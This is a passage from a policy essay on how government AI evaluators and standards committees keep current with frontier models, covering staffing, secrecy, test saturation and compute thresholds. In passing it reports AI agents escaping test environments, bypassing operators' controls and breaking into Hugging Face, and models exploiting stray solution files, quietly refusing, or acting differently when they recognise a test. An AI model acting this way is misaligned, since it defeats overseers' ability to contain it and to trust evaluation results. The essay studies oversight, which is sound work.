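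Even an honest company's figures can mislead experts who can't test the model themselves. CAISI found that DeepSeek's scores gave too favourable a picture, although the one it checked was right. It could establish both only because it had the weights. An expert who had only OpenAI's figures on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its permitted scope would have had little reason to expect AISI's very different result.

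### Hiring people who have seen the models

A government can also gain expertise by hiring people who recently worked at a developer. These recruits know things that outsiders can't learn through an API, such as which internal tests the engineers trust and which safeguards they added in a hurry. Many of AISI's technical staff came from AI companies. A government could also arrange a secondment, in which a developer lends it an employee who later returns.

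This knowledge starts to go out of date the day she leaves the developer. Suppose a team of 30 hired all its members straight from developers, at regular intervals, and each stayed equally long.

| Length of stay | Average time since leaving a developer | New recruits needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 60 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 30 |
| 2 years | 12 months | 15 |
| 4 years | 24 months | 7 or 8 |

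Short stays keep inside knowledge fresh, but a team that replaces everyone twice a year would spend much of its time training newcomers. It would also lose people just as they became good at testing models for a government, which is a different job from building them. Some inside knowledge lasts longer, since a recruit may know for years whom to call at her old company and how candid they are likely to be.

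The people with the most recent knowledge also have the strongest conflicts of interest. A recruit who still owns shares in a developer could profit from a favourable verdict on its models. Selling the shares would remove that incentive, but she may still want her former colleagues to do well, or may judge them too harshly in order to seem fair. A secondment creates a greater conflict, because she would be testing the products of a company that will soon pay her again. The institute could keep her away from that company's models, but those are the ones she knows best. If she works on competitors' models, those companies may share less with the institute.

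Collin Burns had given up his Anthropic shares but lasted only four days as head of CAISI in April 2026, and accounts differ on why. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), he was still onboarding when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead, and an official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so politics may have mattered more than any worry about biased tests.

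Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A capable manager can direct testers without having built frontier models. But Fall left after three months, and by Straight Arrow's count he was the third head of the testing agency to leave in about a year.

A reported plan would move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, about a tenth of its staff of roughly thirty. A White House official told The Information that the move would bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI, according to CNA. The White House might well get better advice, but the three would presumably have less time for testing. CAISI has also lost other staff, according to the Associated Press.

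AISI has also changed leaders, from Beaumont in 2025 to Henry de Zoete in 2026. It has many more technical staff, so it can absorb a few departures more easily, but its headcount doesn't measure how long people stay or how recently they worked at a developer. Those two figures would better indicate how current its inside knowledge is.

People also move from government to AI companies. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a new team on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball worked on policy, not model testing, but testers have similar opportunities. A tester who hopes to work for a developer might hesitate to publish a harsh finding about that company.

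### What stays out of reach

Outsiders can't test a closed model that its developer hasn't released, and former employees can help only if they worked on that model and are free to talk about it. Even after release, outsiders don't get a version without safeguards, which is why *Beyond Success Rate* has no attacking score for Claude Fable 5.

These gaps can also distort comparisons between models that are public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and three closed models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57. CAISI had versions of the closed models without their outer filters. An outsider could have run GLM-5.2 just as CAISI did, but would have had no score for Mythos Preview, and the filters might have lowered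 the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The outsider would probably have concluded that GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models than it was.

Testers who have to wait for release also can't warn anyone beforehand. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model came out. By then anyone could have downloaded a copy, and AISI notes that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or restore its safeguards once people have downloaded it.

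Outsiders can give some warning about open-weight models by tracking closed ones. If a new closed model on general sale can break into company networks, AISI's results suggest that open-weight models may be able to do the same within 4 to 7 months. But an ability that first appears in a model like Mythos Preview, or that filters hide from paying customers, could reach the public in an open-weight model before any outsider could measure it.

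## Whether standards experts can stay current

Outside researchers without early access to a model can at least test it after its release. Many people who write AI standards don't test models at all, so they depend on what testers can tell them.

### From a test to a standard

Suppose the evaluator who built the imitation office network wants other evaluators to avoid her mistakes. Her lessons would normally pass through five stages:

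1. She runs the test, reads the logs, and finds the stray file and the refusals.
2. She writes an internal report that names the model and describes each run.
3. Her institute publishes general guidance based on many such reports.
4. A standards committee uses the guidance, along with other material, to draft a standard.
5. The committee's members agree on a final text and publish it.

Detail is lost along the way, but some lessons get through almost unchanged. *Best Practice* (2026), a testing guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the EU, warns evaluators that models may find solution files left in the test environment. It also advises them to read the transcripts of failed runs in case the model quietly refused. A committee member who has never run a test could put both points into a standard.

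Other lessons are less suited to standards. The evaluator's sense of how many commands a model needs, or whether it would notice that nobody works in the office, belongs in the internal report, because it would probably be wrong by the time a committee had turned it into a rule.

### Confidentiality and classification

The developers' confidentiality terms could stop knowledge at the second stage, though they evidently allow general lessons to be shared. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the agency's draft guidance on testing language models (AI 800-2) as reflecting CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American organisations. The terms are more likely to prevent the sharing of examples that would persuade a sceptical committee, such as the logs of a particular model's runs.

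People who know the classified tests under Executive Order 14409 can't explain them to a standards committee whose members lack clearances. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that they took part in one. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive", but that statement contains no information standards experts can use.

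Some secrecy improves tests by keeping the questions out of models' training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US center. The questions concern knowledge with both good and bad uses, and Scale's head of policy said it was important to keep the data away from the models. Standards experts can learn how Scale built and scored such a test without seeing the questions, so this kind of secrecy does little to hinder them.

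### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 US officials reportedly told CAISI to pause a more useful source, its public reports on models, while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed this from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The instruction came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies.

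On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish again. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the flaws of DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

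It is unclear how far the halt still applies. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 less than three weeks after Budd's letter, and UK AISI and CAISI published one of Kimi K3 six days later. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the halt for a while. The reported reason for the halt should have weakened in August, when the agencies finished their testing framework. But on 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

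The center can publish advice on how to test models, although its results for American models apparently stay inside the government. In October, it and two other agencies issued advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on a draft about uplift studies ("SI" stands for superintelligence). These studies measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search.

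Advice on standards is less useful without evaluation results to support it. A committee that has read CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4-Pro, for instance, knows why a standard should require evaluators to choose their tests before they see any scores. Without such examples, its members would find it harder to tell which rules are important. American committees can also read AISI's published reports, which make up for some of the loss.

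### Four efforts to write the lessons down

CAISI wrote AI 800-2 with about as much access to frontier models as any US government body has. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. In July the international network was still citing the draft, although new research had already added to it. In March, during the comment period, AISI published its finding that evaluators were giving models far too few tokens.

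People without special access could also contribute. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers sent CAISI their findings on how reliably AI agents behave. CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the comments it received, so standards experts elsewhere can learn from them only if the commenters publish them, as the Princeton group did.

CAISI's work on agents is further from becoming a standard. In January it asked for advice on securing agents, due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). In February it launched a wider programme, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes as producing voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization". CAISI has the same access to models for this work as for AI 800-2, but the companies would write the standards.

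Anyone who met the March deadline was writing four weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos and four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their answers about how to keep attackers from hijacking an agent might still be useful, but any assumption that agents would stay inside a test environment would have looked naive by August.

The October guidance on incidents quickly filled part of that gap. It came out about three months after the Hugging Face attack and five months after a workshop on the subject. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that it contains ten voluntary practices for cases where agents act without instruction and bypass their operators' controls. The guidance draws on older guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on the center's own tests of frontier models and their safeguards. So a small team with recent experience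 can produce advice fast, at least when the advice is voluntary and needs no committee's agreement.

The international network's guide had more authors, and their access was less equal. The British and American institutes test unreleased models, while several other members have much less access. The guide builds on AI 800-2 and came out five to six months after it. It covers only automated tests of what a model can do, with software grading the answers. The network left out agents, safeguards, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, though it may cover some of them later. These topics include much of what worried governments in 2026.

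The network's guide described inference scaling, the gain in performance from larger token budgets, as "more relevant in agentic evaluation contexts". That remark already looked doubtful the month the guide appeared, when McFadyen and colleagues reported much bigger gains on expert exam questions than on two sets of agent tasks in software. AISI belongs to the network and published a briefing on that study, so people within the network could have corrected the remark.

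The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has aged better because it is much less specific. Independent experts drafted it over about ten months, and some of them may never have used an unreleased model. According to the international network, an appendix to the code requires developers' evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that a test must measure what it is meant to measure, its results must hold outside the laboratory, and other people must be able to repeat it. New models are unlikely to make these requirements obsolete.

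### Drafting times and the life of a hard test

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test made of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. It used the standard software setup, so the two scores are comparable.

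| What happened | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| NIST took comments on AI 800-2 | 30 January to 31 March 2026 | 60 days |
| NIST takes comments on its uplift draft | 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 90 days |
| The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% | March to 3 September 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| The international network built on AI 800-2 | January to July 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
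| NIST turned a workshop on AI incidents into a report | 14 May to early November 2026 | Nearly 6 months |
| Scale and CAISI produced their first joint test | February 2025 to late October 2026 | About 20 months |

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop drew more than 400 people. NIST took about as long to summarise the workshop as the best models took to go from almost no success on ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST next plans to revise its main guidance on cybersecurity incidents, which will take longer still. An international standard would normally come even later, because many national bodies have to agree on it.

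If a committee had named ARC-AGI-3 in March as a test that no model could pass, its draft would have been wrong before most committees could have finished it. ARC-AGI-3 may be an unusually fast case, but models also beat Zero Energy, AISI's own hard test, the first time AISI used it. DualChem starts with less room for models to improve, because the best of about 30 frontier models that Scale tested on it already answered roughly 67 per cent of the questions correctly.

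This comparison is unfair to standards that don't name any test. The international network tells evaluators to check whether a test is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. That instruction did not go out of date between March and September. Evaluators need the latest scores to follow it, but they can usually look them up.

Astra's scores also show why a standard needs to specify the setup as well as the test. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent when the foundation used software with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of earlier steps. A committee that asked only for "the ARC-AGI-3 score" could have been given either score.

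### What in a standard needs recent practice

Standards for testing AI contain at least three kinds of material, which go out of date at very different speeds.

| Content | Example | Need for current hands-on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Process duties | Confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work | Low |
| Measurement methods | Adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results from another | Moderate, and higher for agents |
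| Numerical thresholds | Examine any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations | High for thresholds that describe models |

A process duty specifies who must do what, and when. Under the October guidance on incidents, developers should watch for unexpected activity, stop it, check that they have contained the agent, and notify the government. A drafter needs to know that agents sometimes escape, but she can learn this from a public incident report without having seen it happen with the newest model.

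Measurement methods depend more on experience. The international network advises evaluators to divide their questions into three groups: a handful to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80 per cent to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent to produce the final score. An evaluator who adjusts her prompts until the model does well on certain questions can't then use those questions as a fair test.

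Suppose she has 100 questions and uses three to explore, 75 for the adjustments and 22 for the final score. If the model answers 11 of the 22 correctly, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28 to 72 per cent. That is too wide for most purposes, and a statistician could spot the problem without using an AI model. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in a group usually matters more than the group's share of the total.

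NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three common tests to demonstrate a better way of calculating uncertainty. One of those tests, BIG-Bench Hard, dates from 2022. The method should remain useful long after these models and tests are obsolete.

Other methods need somebody who has worked with recent models. The network warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and may do so without mentioning it. Researchers still don't know how to measure this reliably. A committee with no current tester would mostly be guessing if it wrote a fixed procedure for detecting this behaviour today.

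Thresholds go out of date fastest when they describe the models themselves. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments had begun to use the amount of compute used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be, because they often learned its actual abilities only after training or even release. The usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which governments meant to raise over time so that it applied to only a few frontier models.

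GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. If GPT-4 is the frontier in 2023 and growth is steady, that means multiplying by about 3.7 each year:

10,000^(1/7) ≈ 3.7

The largest training run would then pass the threshold a little over a year after GPT-4, and by 2030 the largest run would use 2,000 times the threshold amount of compute. Many ordinary models would presumably exceed the threshold too. Someone has to keep updating it, and a standards expert can do that from published estimates of training compute. But she needs test results to know whether the new threshold still picks out dangerous models.

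A threshold based on ability would need even more frequent review. Before April 2025, no model could solve AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. If a committee had then chosen a 50 per cent success rate as its sign of exceptional danger, Mythos Preview would have passed it a year later with 73 per cent. The committee would have to decide whether the danger had become common or the puzzles had stopped being a good measure of it, and that decision should be made by people who have read the test logs.

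### Are general standards good enough?

Standards writers may reply that they keep their texts general on purpose. A standard that specified 2.5 million tokens per run would have been misleading within a year or two, while one that requires evaluators to justify and publish their token budget could last for decades.

NIST has taken this approach in another draft. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests. NIST intends the method to be adaptable to anything from ordinary statistical models to AI agents. Writing it required an understanding of measurement, but probably not experience with the latest model.

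This is a good reply to the claim that every standards expert needs early access. Most process duties and many methods can be written in general terms, and the people who write them can work mainly from testers' reports.

However, a general rule leaves the hard decisions to whoever applies it. In its July guide, the international network advised evaluators to prevent cheating by disabling internet access "where not essential". AISI had a reason for leaving internet access on in the hacking tests that went wrong that month, so it may well have complied with the advice. The rule was sensible, but AISI applied it using an outdated judgement of the risk.

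A vague rule is also easy to satisfy on paper. A company might say that a week of access meets the EU code's requirement of "appropriate" access, and only someone who knows how long it takes to build and repeat a test can explain why a week is too short.

A committee could keep the duties and general methods in the main standard and put the numbers in a separate annex, which a small group of current testers would revise every few months. But companies prefer stable rules, and frequent changes make it harder to compare this year's results with last year's. To help with comparison, evaluators could report results under both the old and new numbers for a few months after each revision.

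### A secret threshold

Standards experts can't see the most important American threshold, the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right technical skills would be there to catch errors.

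This overstates the NSA's power a little, since two other agencies help develop the tests and the director has to consult other officials. But he makes the final decision, and the officials he consults may not have run the tests.

It is also not unusual for one body to write a test and apply it. AISI does so, and the US road safety agency both sets standards for cars and crash-tests them. People who run their own test also tend to find its faults sooner. The public's main protection in these cases is publication. AISI disclosed the configuration mistake in Zero Energy, so readers could allow for it. If the NSA's test had a similar fault, few people outside the agencies would find out.

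The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that keeps the test secret. The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors, and the government would still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money.

The centres depend on the government. Several already work for the agencies whose tests they would check, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. They would be freer to disagree with OpenAI than with the NSA. Their check would also take time from a review that can last at most 30 days, although they could avoid this by checking the test and its threshold before any model arrives. Even so, having a second technical group see the test would be a clear improvement, and it would give more experts practice with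 frontier models.

The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for qualifying as a trusted partner. Those criteria would mostly cover what a company does and how well it protects a model, so standards experts could write them in public now, without access to anything secret.

### How standards experts could keep up

A standards expert who doesn't run tests needs regular conversation with people who do, just as Harry Collins did with physicists. A large annual workshop is unlikely to be enough. NIST's consortium of outside organisations has a group on the monitoring and containment of agents, whose members commented on the October guidance. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to use the group to bring together organisations that build and test highly capable agents. Joining a group like this would give a standards expert regular contact with testers, though the testers might not be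 able to discuss anything covered by their agreements with developers.

Institutes could also lend testers to committees. If three of CAISI's thirty or so staff each gave one day a week to standards work, it would take up 0.6 of a full-time post, or about 2 per cent of the staff's time. That seems manageable, provided CAISI doesn't first lose three other people to the White House.

Documents are only indirect evidence of how current their authors are. An expert may know far more than a cautious draft contains, or may have copied a sound rule without understanding it. Researchers would learn more by asking committee members when they last tested a new model, whom they call about a result they don't understand, and which clauses of their latest standard they would already change. They could also give members a flawed test plan and see whether those who test models find more of the faults than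 those who only read about models.
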